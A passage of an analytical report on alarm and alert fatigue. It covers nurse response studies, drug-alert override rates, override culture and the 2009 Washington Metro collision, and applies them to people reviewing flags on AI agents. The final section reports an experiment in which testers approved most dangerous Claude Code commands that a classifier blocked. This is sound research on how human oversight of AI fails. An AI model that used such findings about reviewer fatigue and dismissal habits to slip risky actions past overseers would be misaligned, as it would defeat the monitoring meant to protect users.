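### The video study of 2015

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Half of the patients were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward. Up to six cameras in each room covered the patient, the monitor and every door and window, and they recorded 5,070 alarms in 210 hours. Research assistants, and then a physician, judged whether each alarm was valid and whether it was actionable. An alarm counted as actionable if it was valid and led to treatment or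 a bedside consultation, or if it should have done so but the staff missed or misread it.

By this standard, 87.1% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99.0% of those on the ward were nonactionable. In intensive care, 75.6% of these alarms were valid, so most of the nonactionable ones were true but unimportant. On the ward, only 38.9% were valid, so most of the nonactionable ones were false.

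Bonafide and colleagues measured how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after an alarm. They timed only types of alarm that could signal a threat to life, and only when no clinician was already in the room. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward, where each nurse typically had two to four patients instead of one or two. For each alarm, they also counted the nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the preceding 120 minutes, then compared response times across three levels of that count. All times in the table are in minutes.

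| Nonactionable alarms in preceding 120 minutes | Alarms timed | Time to answer 50% | Time to answer 75% | Time to answer 90% | Time to answer 95% | Modelled response time (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 2.8 (1.9–3.8) |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 22.5 | 26.0 | 5.3 (4.0–6.7) |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 8.5 (4.3–12.7) |
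| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 7.7 (6.3–9.1) |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 11.5 (9.6–13.3) |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 15.6 (11.0–20.1) |

The modelled times in the last column, which people are most likely to quote, rise steadily in both settings. They come from an accelerated failure-time model, which assumes that heavier exposure lengthens every response time by the same factor. The observed times on the ward don't fit that assumption. The median rose from 9.8 to 11.6 minutes and then fell to 8.3 in the group with the most alarms, while the time needed to answer 75% of alarms more than tripled, from 17.8 to 57.6 minutes. So half of the alarms in the busiest group got a response about as quickly as in the other groups, but a quarter waited nearly an hour or longer.

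In intensive care, by contrast, the median response time rose tenfold, from 1.6 to 16.0 minutes, while the time to answer 95% of alarms rose by only about a third. The modelled response time for the busiest group was 8.5 minutes, about half the median that the cameras recorded. That group contained only 27 alarms, and the model could not reliably separate the busiest group from the middle one in either setting. The modelled times are reasonable evidence of an upward trend, but a poor estimate of the response time in any particular group.

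### Did the alarms cause the delays?

Bonafide and colleagues say only that alarm fatigue could explain their findings. They had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill each patient was, and both could matter a great deal. A busy afternoon can produce more alarms and also leave a nurse less time to answer them, so slower responses would accompany more alarms even if nobody were fatigued. Severity could have the opposite effect, because a very sick child may set off more alarms and also get quicker visits, which would hide part of a real fatigue effect.

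Delays could also cause alarms. A loose sensor may keep triggering them until somebody reattaches it, so a patient whose nurse rarely visits could have both long waits and many nonactionable alarms. A single visit can also end the wait for several alarms. The 58 alarms in the busiest ward group therefore don't represent 58 separate decisions, and they may come from only a few patients. The statistical test allowed for repeated alarms answered by the same nurse, but that can't make up for having too few patients.

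Where the researchers had earlier alarm data, they first approached nurses whose patients were in the top quarter for alarm rates. The study is therefore a poor guide to how many alarms an average patient produces, and perhaps to the average delay. But this selection doesn't by itself create a link between alarms and delay, and it gave the researchers more of the patients with frequent alarms they needed for the comparison.

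The result is also limited because the study measured exposure by counting alarms from one patient, not everything the nurse heard from all patients. Fatigue from noise in general should slow a nurse's response to every patient, but the study came closer to testing whether nurses are slow to answer a particular baby after learning that his monitor goes off whenever he kicks. One of the nurses interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described silencing an alarm without checking when the same one has sounded continuously for days from one patient. A reviewer of AI flags could just as easily learn to skip flags about one particular agent, and an average across the whole queue would not reveal it.

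### The larger study of 2017

Bonafide then led a larger study at the same hospital, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2017. It used 551 hours of video covering 100 children and 38 nurses on one inpatient unit. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. That is about 0.4%, roughly half the precision of System A. The researchers now had enough data to consider many influences together, and the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time.

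Several other things did, as Healio's figures show:

| Faster condition | Minutes | Slower condition | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than two patients | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse has a year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient is on the complex care service | 5.3 | Patient is not | 11.1 |
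| Patient's earlier alarms needed intervention | 5.5 | Earlier alarms did not | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the hospital's own summary, reports that nurses also became a little slower with each hour of their shift. Healio's account gives an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes, while the hospital's gives an average of seven minutes, but both report the same direction of effect for every factor they share.

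Staffing affects response times enough to make the 2015 result look doubtful. Nurses with more than two patients took three times as long to respond as nurses with one, so even a modest tendency for busy nurses to have patients with many alarms could produce a false trend. I give the 2017 study more weight on this point because it was larger and adjusted for more factors.

The study does not show that volume is harmless. Healio reports that it "did not affect" response but gives no margin of error, so there could still be a small effect. The study also excluded intensive care, where the median had risen most in 2015. More than 99% of the alarms these nurses worked with were useless. If the nurses had learned years ago to expect that, another two hours of useless alarms would have taught them nothing new. The newest nurses responded twice as fast as the others, which may be because people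 gradually learn to discount alarms or because novices can't yet tell which ones matter.

*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital, offers a little evidence against a strong long-run effect. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. But the nurses rated their own fatigue, and those who worked fewer days may still have heard many alarms over long careers.

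The responses to the 50 actionable alarms matter most for estimating the response probability. Nurses responded to these in less than a minute on average, which CHOP Research Institute interprets as a sign that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. The ten-minute figure mostly measures how long nurses left alarms that needed no action, and leaving those alone does little harm. A unit can therefore have a very long average response time and still have a high response probability.

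Fifty alarms are too few to establish how high, though. If the average is a mean, at most four of the 50 responses can have taken ten minutes or longer, because five would account for all 50 minutes of total response time. Four in 50 would still be a failure rate of 8% against a ten-minute deadline. If the average is a median, nearly half of the responses could have taken that long. Bonafide's group suggested that nurses use rules of thumb to judge whether an alarm is likely to signal a threat to life, drawing on many of the factors in the table above. Such rules should work well for patients who are already causing concern, but worst for those who most need an alarm, the patients who seemed fine and suddenly aren't.

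### Total alarms and false alarms

The review's other study of alarm burden, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013), tried to separate the number of alarms from their accuracy. It examined low-oxygen alarms among adults recovering from orthopaedic surgery, using time stamps from the system that notified the nurses. Paine and colleagues report that nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest and 42.3 seconds for patients in between. Exposure to false alarms was not associated with response time.

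This suggests that the nurses were short of time, not that they distrusted the monitor. But the difference is only about 12 seconds, it barely reached statistical significance, and patients with many alarms may have needed more care of every kind. A 2003 study of a cardiac care unit by Billinghurst and colleagues, also in the review, suggests that accuracy does matter, since nurses there responded more slowly when their patients were sicker and a smaller share of their alarms were valid. The hospital studies neither confirm nor refute the clear effect of precision found in the laboratory experiments.

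*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) reports how nurses responded to 5,451 critical alarms in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns. The researchers watched the doors of ten premature infants' private rooms for 2,369 hours, using a small camera that took a picture every five seconds. When an alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds 26% of the time. The median response time was 55 seconds, but this includes only the nurses who arrived within 90 seconds.

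The nurses had some good reasons not to go to every alarm. Every critical alarm appeared on a handheld device, and screens outside the room showed the infant's heart and oxygen traces. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, so many ended before a nurse could have reached the room. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds were about 1.5 times as high for slow-heart-rate alarms and about a third as high for ventilator alarms. Infants with acute problems such as infections tended to get more responses than infants with chronic lung disease, whose alarms the nurses probably expected.

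Joshi and colleagues did not include the number of alarms in their statistical model, but their figures for each infant allow a rough check of whether nurses responded less when there were more alarms. When an alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds about 10% of the time for the infant with the fewest alarms (75), compared with about 17% and 28% for the two infants with the most (1,573 and 1,284). The infant with 75 alarms had the lowest response rate of all ten, which would be unexpected if volume were the main influence on these nurses. However, ten infants are too few to settle the question, particularly as the researchers chose infants who were likely to produce many alarms.

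Nurses elsewhere make similar judgements. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms in pediatric unit* describes a study in which researchers observed nine nurses for 61.3 hours. The nurses decided not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because the situation was reassuring, such as when a medical team was already in the room. A family's presence may be reassuring too, since a parent can call for help, which may be why the children in the 2017 study waited longer when their families were present.

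The more recent *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from two months at three Swedish emergency departments. The two larger departments had an alarm every 30 seconds on average. About 85% of all the alarms were for technical faults such as a loose electrode. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe clinical alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. In the fitted trend, when an hour has 100 more alarms, confirmation takes less than one second longer for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds longer for the less severe ones.

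Busy staff seem to prioritize urgent alarms and let the others wait. Other explanations are possible. Less severe alarms go silent on their own if the patient recovers, so there is much less pressure to confirm them, and busy hours bring more patients as well as more alarms. Staff can also confirm an alarm without treating the patient, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were false.

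Experiments could avoid some of these problems, but they need to report responses to actionable alarms separately. In a simulator study by Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, nurses and assistants addressed 68.9% of 18 alarms, but 86.7% of 11 once the researchers had removed seven nonactionable ones. Both sets contained the same eight actionable alarms. The published percentages combine all types, so participants could have handled those eight equally well in both conditions.

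Much of the newer research measures how nurses say they feel. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 articles that report headaches, stress and exhaustion. In one of them, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. These findings are good reasons to reduce the noise, but they don't show how likely nurses are to respond to an alarm. In *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses*, nurses scored high overall on alarm fatigue but said they responded immediately.

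### Deaths attributed to alarm problems

In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related "sentinel events", its term for serious and unexpected harm to patients. Shanmugham and colleagues cite 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration. Bråberg and colleagues describe a patient whose alarms staff turned off after an operation and did not turn back on. The patient developed breathing trouble that nobody noticed, and died. Another patient died from a lack of oxygen while the monitoring equipment was off. Other patients died after nurses failed to respond to alarms for a low heart rate, and the original report attributed this to alarm fatigue.

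These cases show that neglected alarms can kill. They also show failures that a study of response times would miss, such as when somebody has switched the alarm off. In the four-step chain, a correct alarm then never reaches the first step, which lowers the sensitivity of the system as people actually use it. The equivalent for AI flags would be a team that mutes a noisy monitor and forgets about it.

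Incident counts don't measure how often people fail. To turn 566 deaths into a rate, we would need to know the period they cover and how many alarms in that period required action, which hospitals rarely count. Staff may not report some deaths, or may not realize that an alarm was involved. Deaths classed as "alarm-related" can also result from broken equipment or badly chosen settings, as well as from nurses' fatigue.

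It is also hard to establish afterwards that fatigue caused a missed alarm. Almost any investigation will find many useless alarms beforehand, because there are many even on days when nothing goes wrong. A fairer test would compare the number of alarms in the hours before each miss with the number on similar shifts when staff caught a true alarm. If the counts were about the same, volume would be a poor explanation for the miss.

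### From a delay to a failure probability

The hospital studies mostly report delays, whereas the response probability requires a yes or no. A deadline converts one into the other. If *T* is the time until somebody responds and *d* is the latest time at which a response still helps, then

probability of a late response = P(*T* > *d*)

The share of alarms still unanswered when the deadline passes depends on the whole distribution of response delays, so the average delay isn't enough to calculate it.

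Suppose a nurse on the ward in the 2015 study has 25 minutes to reach the patient. With 0 to 29 recent nonactionable alarms, nurses had answered 90% of alarms by then, so 10% were late. With 80 or more, nurses had answered 50% by 8.3 minutes and 75% by 57.6 minutes in the published data, so between 25% and 50% were late at 25 minutes. We can estimate a single figure by drawing a straight line between those two points. Twenty-five minutes is about 34% of the way along it, so nurses had answered about 50% + 0.34 × 25%, or 58%, and about 42% were late. The other figures below are calculated the same way.

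| Recent nonactionable alarms (ward) | Late with a 10-minute deadline | Late with a 25-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | about 49% | 10% |
| 30–79 | more than 50% | about 23% |
| 80 or more | about 49% | about 42% |

The most heavily alarmed patients seem no worse off than the least heavily alarmed when the deadline for a response is 10 minutes, but their rate of missed deadlines is about four times as high when it is 25 minutes. Someone who looked only at the modelled response time of 15.6 minutes might think a 25-minute deadline was safe, although about four in ten alarms went unanswered for longer than that.

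The 42% is also uncertain. If the 58 alarms were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 29% to 54%, but they come in clusters, so the true range is wider. When the deadline varies, the analyst can average the share of late responses over the possible deadlines. If half of emergencies allowed 10 minutes and half allowed 25, it would be about 30% in the lightest group and 45% in the heaviest.

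A nurse who arrives on time has completed only the first two steps of the chain. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* used a stricter standard and counted a response as effective only if a nurse checked the type of alarm, interpreted the signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Before the researchers introduced the manual, intensive care nurses met this standard for 38.9% of alarms. A separate penalty for ignoring alarms would count neglect twice, because the 2015 data already show a long delay both when a nurse decides that an alarm isn't worth a visit and when a nurse is busy with another patient.

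The largest uncertainty is whether the delays measured across all alarms also apply to the correct ones. On the 2015 ward, 99% of alarms needed no action, so the table almost entirely shows how long nurses took to answer those. In the 2017 study, nurses responded far faster to actionable alarms, presumably because they had other clues about which patients were in danger. The text messages sent to nurses' phones in 2015 contained only the room number and the word "monitor", so any such clues had to come from elsewhere. A reviewer whose queue shows only "suspicious action, agent 14" may have no clues until they open the flag.

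An analyst can therefore treat recognizable and unrecognizable flags separately. Suppose reviewers can recognize 80% of correct flags before opening them and respond late to only 2% of those. Suppose they respond late to the other 20% as often as the nurses in the busiest ward group, 42% of the time. They would then respond late to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42%, or 10%, of all correct flags. If the display showed so little that reviewers could recognize only 20% of correct flags, they would respond late to 34%, with no change in the number of flags or their precision.

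## What override rates and workplace habits reveal

Filming nurses is slow and expensive, but prescribing software records every response automatically. When a doctor orders a drug that could harm the patient because of an allergy, another drug or weak kidneys, the software shows an alert. The doctor can change the order or *override* the alert by dismissing it or going ahead despite it. In one study, Ancker and colleagues analyzed about 1.6 million alerts.

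Override rates have stayed high. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the same range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Direct observation gave similar results. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018), researchers watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in England override 69% of 199 alerts.

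An override can be the right decision, and we should expect good reviewers to override often when most alerts are wrong. Alert fatigue, which people often blame for these rates, is therefore only one possible explanation.

### Why the override rate says so little

Suppose a queue receives 2,000 flags with a precision of 5%, so 100 are correct. A perfect reviewer acts on those 100 and overrides the rest, while a careless reviewer acts on 100 chosen at random.

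| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer acts | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Perfect reviewer overrides | 0 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Careless reviewer acts | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Careless reviewer overrides | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |

Both reviewers override 95% of flags, but the first misses no correct flags and the second misses 95% of them. The figure we need is the share of *correct* flags that the reviewer overrides. If we call it *m*, and call the share of wrong flags that the reviewer overrides *k*, then at precision *p*

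override rate = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *k*

At 5% precision, overrides of correct flags can add at most five percentage points to the override rate, so the rate mostly reflects how reviewers treat wrong flags. It proves that reviewers are overriding correct flags only when it is higher than 1 − *p*, which is 95% here. If reviewers overrode 98% of flags, at least three of those percentage points would have to come from correct flags, so *m*, the share of correct flags overridden, would be at least 60%. At an override rate of 95% or below, *m* could be zero.

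The override rate can also change without any change in behaviour. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Removing half of all alerts would produce this drop if the pharmacists had always overridden the retired alerts and still treated the rest as before.

### Studies that judged each override

Some researchers have reviewed patients' records to decide whether each override was appropriate. Karen Nanji's group in Boston did this first for outpatients. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, the study covered 157,483 alerts, and an average of 53% of overrides were appropriate. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) then covered hospital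 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* reports that about 60% of overrides in that study were appropriate, but only 2.2% of overrides of kidney-function alerts were.

The share of overrides that are appropriate still isn't the figure we need. Suppose experts check the 1,900 overrides of a third reviewer in the example above and find 98% of them appropriate. The other 2% are 38 correct flags, and there were only 100 correct flags in the queue, so a reviewer with an apparently excellent record missed 38% of them. In general, if *u* is the share of overrides that are inappropriate,

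*m* = *u* × override rate / *p*

To calculate *m* for the outpatient study, we would also need the number of accepted alerts that were correct. HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* reports 82,889 overrides, which is enough to fill in part of the table. We count an alert as correct if overriding it was inappropriate, and we assume the 53% average holds for all overrides.

| | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Total |
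|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | unknown | unknown | 74,594 |
| Overridden | about 39,000 | about 43,900 | 82,889 |

If every accepted alert was correct, clinicians overrode 39,000 of about 113,600 correct alerts, or 34%. If only half of the accepted alerts were correct, they overrode 51% of the correct alerts. The minimum is 34%, because any wrong alert among the accepted ones reduces the total number of correct alerts and raises the share that clinicians overrode.

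The same calculation works for each type of alert, using the outpatient figures that Poly and colleagues list:

| Outpatient alert | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate | Minimum share of correct alerts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 7% |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 22% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 70% |
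| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 76% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they wrongly dismissed about six of every 100 allergy alerts and 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. A manager who looked only at override rates would miss this difference.

These figures also depend on what the experts consider appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found an override rate of 78.2% for kidney alerts, almost the same as in Nanji's study over the same three years, but classed 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides as appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji's study. For drug interaction alerts, the share of overrides classed as appropriate ranges from 0% to 95% across the studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues. Experts within a study usually agreed closely, so much of this spread probably comes from different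 criteria, as well as from real differences between hospitals and their alerts.

An accepted alert isn't always a success either. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* sampled both overridden and accepted alerts, which we need to complete the two-by-two table. But many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert later placed the same order again, so the researchers counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. A reviewer of AI flags could similarly pause an agent and then let it continue unchanged, and the log would still record a response to the flag.

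### Workload or repeated alerts?

Ancker and colleagues linked falling acceptance to the number and repetition of reminders, not to the amount of work. The raw averages show the same pattern. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them on average, while those who received fewer accepted 26.7%. Acceptance was 17.0% among clinicians with an above-median share of repeated reminders and 25.4% among the others. It hardly differed between clinicians with many patients a year (20.7%) and those with few (21.7%).

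But their study measured acceptance, not *m*. If the extra reminders were mostly worthless, clinicians were right to reject them, and acceptance would fall even if they handled every important reminder well. A chart review they cite, by Miller and colleagues, comes closer to measuring *m*. Experts identified inappropriate overrides of drug interaction alerts, and the only factor associated with these was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence that many unimportant alerts lead people to dismiss important ones.

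Showing a clinician the same alert again would also rarely correct a mistaken override. Clinicians overrode repeated reminders for the same patient 87.9% of the time when they had overridden the first one, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. In many of these cases, the original reason for the override probably still applied.

### How dismissal becomes normal

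An *override culture* is the set of shared habits, incentives and settings that make dismissing flags the normal response in a workplace. It can develop without anyone deciding to be careless. At 5% precision, only 1 flag in 20 is correct, so a new reviewer who dismisses flags without reading them is right 95% of the time and may never hear about the real problems they missed.

New staff also learn from colleagues to ignore alerts. PSNet describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts". Experienced people presumably gave this advice because on most days it would have saved time and done no harm.

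Incentives often encourage dismissal too. When a reviewer stops to investigate a flag, everybody sees the delay immediately and knows who caused it, while the harm from a wrong dismissal may appear weeks later in another department, or never. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and getting an alert about something else, which "right then is not a priority". Managers who complain about slow work but never check dismissals make this conflict worse.

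PSNet reports that software developers have been reluctant to remove useless alerts because they fear legal liability if a patient is then harmed. Keeping the alerts protects the developers but leaves clinicians with more of them to dismiss.

Many systems prompt users for a reason when they override an alert, but the answer may not show that they thought about it. Poly and colleagues found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". Both can be good reasons, but a prescriber can select either one without reading the alert, and only a later check of the patient's chart will show whether the monitoring happened. The reasons in their review also include "other" with no explanation. A manager who reads a list of these codes may assume that each override was carefully considered.

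Default settings matter because busy people tend to do whatever takes the least effort. If dismissing a flag takes one click and acting on it requires a form, a reviewer in doubt has a reason to dismiss it. Some systems close a flag automatically when nobody responds, so doing nothing has the same effect as dismissing it.

Staff can also prevent alarms from sounding. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review covering 48 studies of alerting, describes hospitals where staff disabled or avoided alarms because nurses had been unable to cope with them before. Standing permissions, which let a coding agent act without asking each time, similarly remove prompts. The override rate may then look better because warnings that never appeared aren't logged.

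The evidence for these habits comes mostly from interviews and individual cases, which can't show how much each habit adds to the share of correct flags that people miss. Van der Sijs and colleagues noted in 2006 that studies of the thinking behind overrides were lacking. They recommended fixing the software and organizational conditions that produce errors, which seems more promising than asking reviewers to concentrate harder.

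### The Washington Metro collision of 2009

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), explains how thousands of alarms had become so routine that they drew little attention.

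Metro's track was divided into about 3,000 sections called track circuits. Equipment sent an electrical signal through the rails of each section. A train's wheels diverted the signal, and the control system then registered the section as occupied. On 17 June, a crew replaced a part in one circuit and raised its transmitter power. This produced a stray signal that resembled the normal one, so the section registered as empty even when a train was on it. For five days, the circuit failed to detect almost every train.

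On the day of the accident, a slow-moving train stopped entirely inside the faulty section. The control system no longer detected it and commanded the train behind to accelerate to 55 miles per hour. The second driver applied the emergency brake, but by the time the stopped train came fully into view, it was too late to avoid a collision.

Software in the control center looked for circuits that seemed to be occupied without a train, or empty when the surrounding pattern suggested a train was there. The first kind of alarm occurred about 5,000 times a week and the second about 3,000 times. Together they averaged one alarm every 76 seconds across a system divided among three control consoles. About 100 circuits produced most of these alarms, many of them by "bobbing", or flickering between occupied and empty.

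The transit authority classed both kinds of alarm as minor because there were so many. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. The control room could therefore have had a perfect acknowledgment rate even if nobody had looked at the screen. Bobbing circuits also created "ghost" trains on the display. To get rid of these, the software removed a train from the display, without raising an alarm, if all signs of it disappeared for 30 seconds. It deleted more than 1,000 ghosts a week.

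Many of these alarms came from circuits that really were malfunctioning. The transit authority treated them as nonactionable because it did not think bobbing circuits affected the safety of train movements. But the trains could run safely in automatic mode only if every circuit detected them. An organization can therefore produce a very low rate of "actionable" alarms by deciding that real faults need no action.

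The investigators did not blame the controllers. They said it was unclear what controllers were supposed to do about the alarms, and that the display was never meant to warn of an imminent collision. They also concluded that the number of alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. This inference is reasonable, but they based it on the alarm count and did not measure how controllers had responded. The official probable cause was the circuit failure together with the authority's failure to make full use of a better circuit test, which it had developed after two near-collisions in 2005. We therefore can't use the accident to estimate how much 8,000 alarms a week reduce the probability of a response, but it is much better evidence of how an organization can make it normal not to respond.

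The best chance to prevent the collision came in the five days before it. The crew that replaced the part left while the circuit was still bobbing. Its leader reported the problem and expected the next crew to hear about it. The maintenance desk opened a work order, one of ten open on that line, and problems that affected train movements took priority. The next day, other technicians saw the bobbing and wrote it in a logbook. They assumed the first crew would come back, but the NTSB found no basis for this. A supervisor told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains".

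Engineers had also built a software tool after 2005 to find circuits that were failing to detect trains, but it was no longer used. Several groups could have caught the fault, but they gave less protection than their number suggests because the organization treated bobbing circuits as routine and each group could assume that another would deal with this one.

### How to include override culture in an estimate

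To account for override culture, an estimate of the response probability should include a baseline measured at the site, because published override rates vary too much to borrow, even for similar alerts. In a study listed by Poly and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues found that doctors overrode 94% of drug interaction alerts in the emergency department but 57% on general wards. In Ancker's study, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians accepted 0.2%, with the same software. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) found that switching off alerts across a whole hospital was problematic, because knowledge of drugs varied between doctors and patient monitoring varied between departments.

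The baseline to measure is *m*, the share of correct flags that local reviewers override. To estimate it, someone has to sample both the flags that reviewers overrode and those they acted on, and judge each one without seeing the reviewer's decision. *m* should be calculated separately for each main type of flag and, where there are enough data, for each reviewer. Among kidney alerts, 40 prescribers with more than 20 alerts each received almost half of the total and overrode 90.5% of theirs, while the other prescribers averaged 70%, so an overall average would describe neither group.

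Auditing a small sample of overrides won't be enough when precision is low. Suppose System A's reviewers override three of the nine correct flags each day and all 1,000 wrong ones. Only about 0.3% of their overrides are mistakes, so an auditor who checks 100 overrides at random has a 74% chance of finding no mistakes, even though the reviewers are missing a third of the correct flags. The audit needs a much larger sample or seeded flags, which are test cases with known answers.

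The local figure already reflects the site's precision, flag volume and habits, so multiplying it by a further penalty for "bad culture" would count the same failures twice. The figure stops being valid when those conditions change, for example when a new manager sets a target for closing flags or an update makes dismissal the default.

Override culture also makes a second reviewer from the same workplace less useful than simple multiplication suggests. If two reviewers each miss 30% of correct flags and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But suppose a quarter of the correct flags come from a noisy rule that everyone there has learned to dismiss. Each reviewer misses 90% of those and 10% of the rest, which still averages 30%. The share that both miss is now

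0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 21%

The second reviewer reduces the misses from 30% to 21%, not 9%, even though neither reviewer knows what the other decided. The result could be worse if the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already dismissed the flag. Human reliability methods have formulas for this kind of dependence. A reviewer from another team who also missed 30% of correct flags, but was no more likely to miss those from the noisy rule, would reduce the misses to 9%.

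## What is known about people reviewing AI flags

Most of the evidence so far concerns people who respond to sensors and fixed rules. A person who supervises an AI agent must instead judge what the agent is about to do, often from a single line of code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a large experiment on this task and gives figures on how customers behave in their own work.

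Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before it runs a command, and the user approves or rejects the command. In auto mode, a classifier, a separate AI check on each action, makes that decision instead. Approving a dangerous command is equivalent to overriding a correct flag.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

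A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no damage.

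The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. That is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
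| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes were independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of those 116, and the shortfall is larger than chance would usually produce. Commands that the classifier labelled harmless probably looked harmless to people too.

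Each tester reviewed one dangerous command, so the results aren't clustered as the nurses' alarms were, and the 95% confidence interval for the 13.6% catch rate is narrow, at about 12% to 16%. But one command per person can't show how skill varies between testers. Every tester might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or one tester in seven might catch nearly all of them. In the second case, a manager could improve detection a lot by choosing the right reviewers.

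Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But fatigue explains only a small part of the testers' poor result. If they had blocked 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and the extra 36 are only 4% of the 910 they approved. Even testers who had seen few prompts that day approved most of the dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit of approving from their own jobs, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

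### What the study's weaknesses do to the numbers

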